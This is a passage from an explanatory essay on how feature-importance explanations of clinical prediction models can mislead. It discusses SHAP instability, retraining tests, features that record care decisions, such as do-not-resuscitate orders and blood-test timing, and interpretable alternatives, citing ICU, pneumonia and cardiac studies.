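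Their alternative is to run the model again with different values. For example, a developer can change lactate from 4 to 3 and see whether the prediction falls. This is easy for one feature, but for a domain someone has to choose realistic combinations of values, such as the ventilator readings of a similar patient who is recovering. The result shows how the model's output would change, not what would happen to the patient.

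### Two reasons for the same correct alert

Different attribution methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* tested how clinicians react to such disagreements. In 2024, the researchers interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units, using a prototype of a system that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. They showed each participant two real cases in which the alert was correct. For each case, two explanation methods each listed the three factors they identified as contributing most to the alert.

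In one case, Method 1's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm, while none of Method 2's three factors matched it. In the other case, both methods listed the vital sign but ranked it differently.

The participants were not very concerned about the differences. "The fact they don't agree is not [an issue]," said one senior doctor, who could think of many examples in which different evidence led to the same conclusion. Six participants indicated they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse said they would probably always take an alert seriously, even with a poor explanation, because staff were responsible for finding out what was wrong. Twelve of the 14 participants treated the explanations as a prompt to review the patient and weighed them with everything else they knew.

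This is a sensible way to use an alert. Someone would go to the bedside whichever explanation was given, and the patient's condition matters more there than why the software raised the alert. It would be less sensible for a system that recommends a treatment, since the right treatment might depend on the reason. The senior doctor quoted above made a similar distinction, trusting such software to list the patients who needed to be seen but not to choose drugs or doses.

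The participants' tolerance of odd explanations makes it less likely that explanations will expose errors. An odd explanation is a useful warning only if it appears more often with wrong alerts than with right ones. Every alert in the study was correct, so a clinician who dismissed one because of Method 2's reasons would have made a mistake. But if clinicians learn to overlook odd reasons, they will also overlook them when the alert is wrong. With no wrong alerts, the study cannot show how often that would happen. The researchers chose correct alerts partly to see whether imperfect explanations would lead clinicians to reject good predictions. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier, more direct test, which found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

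The study also does not show that Method 1 was more faithful. Method 1 picked out the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but the model made its prediction hours earlier and may have relied on something else. To find out which method was more faithful, the researchers would have had to change the listed vital signs and see how the prediction responded.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

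A hospital usually adopts one model, although many others might have predicted almost as well. The review *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that similarly accurate models often give conflicting attribution scores. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes the same problem in models of gene activity, where the reported genes can depend on which training settings the developer tried.

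Caraker and colleagues proved that, when features are correlated, no ranking can simultaneously be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete (free of ties). This is because one model may rely more on creatinine while another, equally good, relies more on urine output. A ranking that is faithful to both has to change when one model replaces the other. A ranking that stays the same must either be wrong for one of the models or rank the two features equally. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

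One recommendation is to average SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models, which brings the rate of reversals in feature rankings below 1% but leaves some features tied. The average is a good guide to which measurements tend to be useful for predicting the outcome, but if a hospital uses one fixed model, it may describe that model poorly. It is still possible to rank features faithfully for a single model, though the ranking may not hold after the model is updated.

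Ning and colleagues developed ShapleyVIC (Shapley variable importance cloud) to show how much importance varies. They tested it on a random sample of 20,000 adults from intensive care units in Boston, using 21 variables to predict death. The method has four steps:

1. Fit the best logistic regression.
2. Change its weights at random many times, keeping only the versions whose loss is at most 5% above the minimum. Ning and colleagues kept 350.
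3. Score every variable in each version, using Shapley's rule to divide up the improvement in the model's loss.
4. Average each variable's scores, and calculate the range in which its score in another good model would probably fall.

One chart shows the averages as bars with these ranges. Another shows each variable as a horizontal shape that is thickest at the most common scores and coloured by how well the models at each point performed. Creatinine ranked 14th in an ordinary SHAP chart of the best model and 13th on average over the 350 models. But its shape was unusually wide, and it ranked in the top seven in 19 of the models. A developer who happened to choose one of those 19 could have reported creatinine as a leading predictor of death.

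In those 19 models, haemoglobin and haematocrit ranked lower than usual. All three are blood tests, so the total for laboratory results may have changed less than the individual scores, but this is a guess because Ning and colleagues scored the variables separately. They also took the absolute value of every score for the 11 correlated variables, because they hypothesised that large negative scores were artefacts of the correlation. Taking absolute values could make an unhelpful variable look important. *Variable importance analysis with interpretable machine learning for fair risk prediction* later reported that ShapleyVIC generally gave the same findings in subsamples of 2,500 and 500 as in a full clinical dataset.

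Other measurements of SHAP's stability on clinical data vary widely. *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (2026) resampled the training data for a boosted-tree model of opioid use disorder and compared the top 100 diagnosis codes. The average overlap score was 0.765, which means two lists typically shared about 87 codes. *Machine Learning for Sensor Analytics* compared rankings from different training periods for models that predict blood glucose. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.68 for the most stable type of model and 0.49 for XGBoost. The most recent glucose readings consistently ranked near the top, so much of the movement was probably further down the list.

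Two studies found much more stability. In *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia*, the same five features ranked in the top five in at least 98 of 100 resamples of the training data. In *Unraveling immune-inflammation-aging network interactions*, whose model predicts lasting pain after shingles, a typical feature's importance varied by less than 3% of its average over 100 random splits of the data. But the pneumonia study appears to have rescored one trained model on different patients instead of retraining it each time, and the shingles study may have done the same. That would test whether the importance chart depends on the choice of patients, but not whether an equally good model would have a similar chart.

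In *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Matijevic and Yau (2026) fitted neural networks with only six predictors to resampled heart disease data from the Framingham Heart Study. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure ranked as the top two predictors in one network but at the bottom in some others. If both fell in the same networks, a total for blood pressure would have fallen too, so adding up scores does not guarantee stability. A developer can check stability by retraining the model on, say, 20 resampled datasets and printing the range of each domain's total beside the total.

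### Retraining without a domain

A more direct test of a domain's importance is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the accuracy of the two models on patients neither has seen. With five domains, this takes five extra models, or 50 with ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. The developer should use the same training procedure throughout, since poor tuning of the model without the domain would exaggerate the loss of accuracy. The comparison should cover calibration as well as the AUC.

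Au and colleagues compared this test with shuffling in a simulation with three groups of ten features. The second group was almost a copy of the first, and the third was unrelated to both. The component shared by the first two groups affected the outcome twice as strongly as the third group did. The table shows how much the model's error rose when they shuffled a group or left it out, and how much a model using only that group improved on always predicting the average outcome.

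| Group | Shuffled, same model | Left out, model retrained | Used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.64 | −0.01 | 3.93 |
| Second (near-copy of the first) | 2.57 | 0.00 | 3.93 |
| Third (unrelated) | 1.75 | 1.01 | 0.58 |

Shuffling either of the first two groups reduced performance more than shuffling the third, because the trained model was using both. Leaving out just one of them and retraining made no difference, because the new model could get the same information from the other. A developer who looked only at the middle column might discard both groups and lose the most useful information in the data.

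To avoid this mistake, the developer can also remove domains in pairs. Suppose a mortality model has an AUC of 0.80, which falls to 0.79 without laboratory results, to 0.79 without fluids and to 0.73 without both. The large drop for the pair shows that each domain can largely replace the other, perhaps because both contain information about the kidneys. With five domains, there are only ten pairs to test. Small differences in AUC can easily be due to chance, so every comparison needs a confidence interval.

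Retraining a model without a set of measurements shows whether a hospital could do without them, for example whether a model for a smaller hospital needs blood tests that are expensive or slow. It does not show what the model already in use relies on, or explain any one patient's prediction. The existing model may depend heavily on laboratory results even if a retrained model would perform almost as well without them. If the laboratory then changed its equipment and the results shifted, the existing model's predictions could be badly wrong, even though the results had seemed dispensable in the retraining test. Shuffling the laboratory results together across patients and running the existing model on them would reveal that dependence, as long as the developer remembers that some of the shuffled records describe patients who could not exist.

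## Where a correct attribution still misleads a clinician

An importance chart can describe a model accurately and still mislead a physician about the patient or the disease. This happens when a feature records something other than what its name suggests, or when the physician assumes that a feature that predicts an outcome also causes it. The Taichung weaning model has examples of both.

### Do-not-resuscitate orders

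A do-not-resuscitate order tells staff not to attempt CPR if the patient's heart stops. In *Explainable Machine Learning to Predict Successful Weaning*, it was the sixth most important feature in the weaning model and the most important in a second model, trained on the same patients to predict death. Of the 430 patients with an order, 42% came off the ventilator, compared with 67% of the 533 without one.

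Doctors and families usually agree on the order when they already expect a poor outcome, so the feature reflects their judgement. The order does not itself weaken the patient's lungs, but it may affect the outcome if staff then treat the patient less aggressively. The published table gives no dates for the orders, so some may have followed a failed attempt at weaning, in which case the feature would partly record the outcome it is supposed to predict.

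Using the order in the model may be justified, but a doctor could easily misuse the prediction. The order is among the reasons given for one patient's predicted 20% chance of weaning. A doctor who had agreed to the order because the outlook was poor might take the 20% as independent confirmation, even though it partly reflects the doctor's own opinion. The paper suggests that its mortality model could show when staff need to talk to families about end-of-life care, but for patients with an order, that conversation has presumably already taken place.

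### Airway pressure in week 9

Peak airway pressure is the highest pressure the ventilator reaches as it pushes air into the lungs. The paper uses the week 9 value as its example of how to read the SHAP chart, where a lower pressure went with a higher predicted chance of weaning. Week 9 begins on day 57 of ventilation, but the patients who were successfully weaned spent an average of only 34.6 days on a ventilator, so most of them had no airway pressure to measure by then.

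At most about 28% of the weaned patients could have spent 57 days or more on a ventilator. The published standard deviation is 14.0 days, which puts day 57 at 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and in any group the share of people k or more standard deviations above the mean cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 + k²). Yet the paper gives averages for every week up to the ninth under a heading that lists all 539 weaned patients.

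| Week | Peak pressure, weaned (cmH₂O) | Peak pressure, not weaned (cmH₂O) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20.5 | 23.2 |
| 5 | 19.1 | 23.2 |
| 6 | 18.6 | 23.0 |
| 7 | 18.4 | 23.4 |
| 8 | 18.3 | 23.7 |
| 9 | 18.3 | 24.0 |

The average for the weaned patients hardly changes after week 6. If it included only patients still on a ventilator, it would probably rise as the group shrank to those who were hardest to wean. More likely, the researchers carried each patient's last reading forward into the weeks with no data. This is an inference from the averages, since the main text gives no rule for missing weeks.

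If the inference is right, then for most weaned patients "peak airway pressure in week 9" is the last pressure recorded before they came off the ventilator. Staff usually reduce support as a patient recovers and then stop it, so a low last reading is partly a sign that weaning was nearly complete. For a patient still on the ventilator in week 9, the feature is a current measurement.

The researchers may instead have left the empty weeks blank. XGBoost can learn from blanks because each split has a default branch for missing values. The feature would then partly indicate whether the patient was still on a ventilator in week 9, which nearly reveals the outcome. Either way, a doctor who wants a prediction in week 4 does not yet have the information.

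Airway pressure is informative. In week 4, the patients who were later weaned already averaged 2.7 cmH₂O less than the others. The researchers tested models that used only data from before the week in question, as a doctor would have to. These models were right about 70% of the time for weeks 4 to 7 and about 60% for weeks 8 and 9, and the researchers report that importance was distributed similarly across the domains. Ventilation may therefore matter at every stage.

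The domain total of 0.310 for ventilation hides the problem with the later weeks. If the researchers carried readings forward, the total may also count one reading several times under different week numbers. A physician who saw "peak airway pressure, week 9" on a chart might ask how a patient who came off the ventilator in week 5 could have a value for it. A single bar labelled "ventilation" would not prompt that question, but a separate total for each week would.

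### Features that record care

A patient's record contains the result of a blood test and also the fact that someone ordered it at a particular time. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared the two using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each of 272 common tests, they built simple models to predict whether a patient would be alive about three years later. All the models used age, sex and race. Some added the test result, and others added the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind.

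In 174 tests, the result, the timing or both improved on a model that used only age, sex and race. The timing predicted survival better than the result in 118 of these (68%). The white blood cell count shows why:

| White blood cell count | Alive about three years later |
|---|---|
| Normal, tested at 4 am | 85.4% |
| Abnormally high, tested at 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Abnormally low, tested at 4 pm | 93.0% |

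Doctors seldom order blood tests at 4 am unless they are worried about a patient or the patient is already in hospital. Patients whose count was normal but who had last been tested less than a day earlier did worse than patients whose count was abnormal but who had not been tested for at least a year. Having some other tests on record was associated with better survival. One was the cholesterol test, presumably because doctors order it at routine check-ups.

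Agniel and colleagues showed that the timing of a blood test can carry a great deal of information, but they tested one kind of blood test at a time, so their study does not show that timing would outweigh results in a model with hundreds of features. A large model can pick up information about timing even if nobody gives it the hour of the test, for example from the number of results. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthetics and found that those with life-threatening illness had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients.

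A physician reading a domain chart could mistake the effect of testing decisions for biology. A high total for "laboratory results" suggests that the patients' blood chemistry matters to the model, but part of the total may come from how often doctors were worried enough to test it. Researchers made a similar mistake with the glucose levels of critically ill patients. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a 2024 review, describes a daily rise and fall in these levels that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work traced it at least partly to staff taking more samples from sicker patients.

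### Why changing a feature may not change the risk

Nguyen and Mittal (2026), in *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay*, trained a model to predict deaths among intensive-care patients with an irregular heartbeat. Treatment in the first 24 hours with norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, was one of the features that raised the predicted risk. Of the patients who died, 42.8% had received it, compared with 16.2% of the survivors. Doctors give norepinephrine to patients whose blood pressure is dangerously low, so treatment with it is a sign of severe illness even if the drug helps them.

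A drug can have a positive attribution in a model of mortality risk even when it lowers the patient's risk. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients are in shock and all 20 receive norepinephrine. Eight of them die, but without the drug 12 would have died. Of the other 80 patients, four die. A model that knows only who received the drug predicts a 40% risk for treated patients and 5% for the rest. Its average prediction is 12%, so the drug's SHAP value for a treated patient is +28 percentage points. That value correctly describes the model, although the drug has lowered the patient's risk by 20 points. Withholding the drug would reduce the model's prediction from 40% to 5% but raise the patient's real risk from 40% to 60%.

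Clinicians could make similar mistakes with the weaning model. It predicts a better chance of weaning for patients who receive more feeding, but patients who tolerate more food are often already less ill, so feeding them more might not help them come off the ventilator. Peak airway pressure depends partly on the ventilator's settings and partly on how stiff the lungs are. If a doctor turned the pressure down for a patient with stiff lungs, the predicted chance of weaning could improve while the patient got too little air.

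Clinicians sometimes mistake explanations for guides to treatment, as the German cardiologist did with the table of counterfactuals. That table describes changes more directly than a SHAP chart does, so the mistake may be less common with importance scores.

The asthma pattern mentioned at the start is the best-known example of this danger. Researchers found it in the mid-1990s, in a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the extra care for patients with a history of asthma was usually direct admission to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that kept these patients' risk low.

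The project's most accurate models were neural networks. The team could have corrected the asthma error in them but worried about similar errors that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women might also have done well because of extra care. The team chose the less accurate logistic regression for use with patients because they could see and change its weight on asthma.

### Why a sensible explanation proves little

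The asthma rule attracted attention because it looked wrong, but a misleading feature that looks right is harder to catch. High airway pressure is a good medical reason to expect trouble with weaning, so few doctors would question it, whatever week the reading came from. The German participant who was pleased to find NT-proBNP at the top of the chart had learned little about the model's quality, because a sound model would probably rank it highly, but so might a model with a serious fault elsewhere.

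Even a nearly useless model can have a sensible explanation. Nguyen and Mittal also trained a model to predict how long patients would stay in intensive care. On older records from the same hospital, it explained only 3.8% of the variation in length of stay, with an average error of 89 hours. The leading features included fever, early norepinephrine and age, and Nguyen and Mittal call the overall pattern "a coherent and clinically intuitive picture". That description is fair, since these features probably are related to longer stays, but a doctor who saw only the chart would have no reason to suspect how poor the predictions were. Nguyen and Mittal acknowledge that the predictions were weak and that they did not test how clinicians understand the explanations.

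It is even harder for clinicians to judge a domain total implausible. Chan and colleagues thought it made clinical sense that ventilation's share was smaller in models that predicted further ahead. If the share had grown instead, they could have explained that by lasting lung damage. Almost any ranking of ventilation, fluids, physiology and laboratory results would fit some intensive-care patients a doctor has seen.

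How much a sensible-looking chart should reassure a doctor depends on how often faulty models produce one. Suppose, using invented figures, that one model in five has a serious fault. If a chart of single features looks sensible for 90% of sound models and 45% of faulty ones, seeing a sensible chart lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to 11%. If a chart that groups features into domains looks sensible for 99% of sound models and 95% of faulty ones, seeing a sensible chart lowers the chance only to 19%. A broader display will generally be a weaker test for faults.

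A domain chart would probably have hidden the asthma problem as well. Caruana and colleagues list the 46 features of their pneumonia data under patient history, physical examination, laboratory findings and chest X-ray. Asthma is one of 17 features under patient history, along with age, cancer and heart failure, so a single bar for patient history would have looked reasonable.

Pointing out a suspicious feature is not always enough. In the *JAMA* trial, clinicians mostly failed to act on highlighted images that showed a model relying on low bone density, which has little to do with a diagnosis of pneumonia or heart failure. They would probably find it harder to question a model's reliance on do-not-resuscitate orders and airway pressures, which have an obvious connection with weaning.

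### Models that people can read directly

One response is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data with a generalised additive model, which has a curve for each feature showing how many points of risk each value adds or subtracts. To make a prediction, the software adds the number from each curve to a baseline and converts the total from log-odds into a probability. Their model also includes a limited number of charts for pairs of features, such as age and cancer.

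This type of model suits domain totals well, because adding up a domain's curves gives the domain's actual contribution to the patient's score without Shapley values. Only the charts for pairs of features from different domains would still need dividing between those domains.

Caruana and colleagues compared the AUC of this model with that of others on two tasks:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital within 30 days |
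|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The readable model ranked patients about as well as the best alternative on both tasks, which is good evidence that a model of structured records can be readable without losing much accuracy. Its curves also showed several oddities. It had learned the asthma pattern again, along with similar ones for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Patients without a blood urea test had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors did not order the test for people who looked well. The heart-rate curve was strange because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, which meant that their heart rate was either normal or not measured.

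A developer can delete or redraw the asthma curve. But the data cannot show how to redraw it, because almost no patients with asthma went without the extra care. Deleting it may leave part of the pattern in related features, such as wheezing.

Someone also has to read the curves. The pneumonia model has 56 components, which a team could check in an afternoon. The readmission model has 4,456, so Caruana and colleagues examined only the top six for each of three patients. For one patient, all six were drugs, mostly for cancer. Caruana and colleagues point out that the model is not causal and that experts have to work out why such drugs go with a higher risk. A shortlist from a readable model can therefore mislead a doctor much as a SHAP chart can.

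### Tree summaries of a complex model

Another approach keeps the complex model and summarises it with a small decision tree. In *Improving Clinical Translation of Machine Learning Approaches Through Clinician-Tailored Visual Displays*, Wongvibulsin, Wu and Zeger (2020) used a random forest to predict sudden cardiac death in 382 patients, 75 of whom had a fatal or potentially fatal heart rhythm during follow-up. They then fitted a single tree to the forest's predictions for patients it had not trained on, instead of to the outcomes. The tree divides patients into eight groups and accounts for 88% of the variation in the forest's predictions.

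Readers can use the 88% figure to judge how far to trust the summary, but importance charts rarely include such a figure. Wongvibulsin and colleagues warn against reading too much into a tree that fits poorly. The tree also shows how features combine. For example, heart-scan measurements affected risk only for patients who had not previously been hospitalized for heart failure.

The tree also provides domain totals with a simpler meaning than the Taichung totals. Wongvibulsin and colleagues add up the improvement from every split that uses a feature or group of features, and express it as a share of the variation in the forest's predictions. Previous hospital stays for heart failure account for 66.6%. Imaging accounts for 19.8%, the sum of three heart-scan measurements at 13.5%, 5.2% and 1.1%.

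The leading feature is again partly a record of care, because someone had to decide to admit the patient. It may also reflect how researchers counted hospital stays. In the paper's table of patient characteristics, 19 of the 75 patients with a dangerous heart rhythm had been in hospital for heart failure, compared with none of the other 307. Zero is surprising for people with weak hearts whom researchers followed for up to eight years. The table may count only stays that came before a dangerous rhythm, in which case patients who never had one would automatically have a count of zero. A tree that accurately copies the forest would also copy any such flaw.

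Doctors may also not prefer trees, since those in the Pavia study found SHAP charts easier to understand.

### Normal ranges and warnings on the display

Caruana and colleagues would add context to each curve in a deployed system by showing the distribution of patients' values and linking to pages that explain how staff measure the feature and what its normal range is. Clinicians in several of the studies described earlier asked for normal ranges. A normal range shows whether this patient's airway pressure is high, which a domain total cannot, but it does not show whether lowering the pressure would help or whether the reading is four weeks old.

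Adding measurement dates would deal with the last problem. If the display showed "peak airway pressure: 18, last measured on day 34", a doctor could see that the week 9 value was a copy. A label such as "records a treatment decision" beside norepinephrine or a do-not-resuscitate order would also take little space. A general warning that importance does not mean cause would be easier to add, but readers would probably soon stop noticing it. None of the experiments described earlier tested this kind of warning. The transfusion experiment found that adding a written interpretation to a chart changed doctors' decisions, which is a reason to test the wording before using it.

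### Explanations for developers

Developers are better placed than a doctor at the bedside to find these faults, because they have the data and the time to investigate. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) recommends that developers check a model's explanations before any clinical trial. For example, a global chart can reveal that a sepsis prediction model gives high importance to features unrelated to the disease. The paper also recommends masking the features that an explanation ranks highly to see whether the predictions change, which tests whether the explanation is faithful.

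The evidence for this use of explanations is mainly individual cases, but they are convincing. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract about the pneumonia project, describes how the team took the asthma rule to its next meeting with doctors. The doctors said the pattern was probably real, because they regarded asthma as a serious risk factor and admitted such patients quickly. The developers had found the odd rule but needed people who knew how the hospital worked to explain it.

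A search for features unrelated to the disease would find the priest's visit in the mortality model described at the start, but it would miss the week 9 airway pressure, which is closely related to weaning. Developers therefore also need to ask when staff recorded each leading feature, why they recorded it, and whether a doctor would have it at the moment of prediction. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* acknowledges that doctors often order tests because they already suspect a problem, and it measures separately how much the pattern of testing contributes to the predictions.

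The Taichung researchers could similarly retrain the weaning model without do-not-resuscitate orders, and again without any reading from after a patient left the ventilator. If the AUC stayed close to the original 0.908, neither would matter much to the model's performance, but a sharp drop would show doctors that much of the model's apparent predictive ability came from decisions their colleagues had already made.
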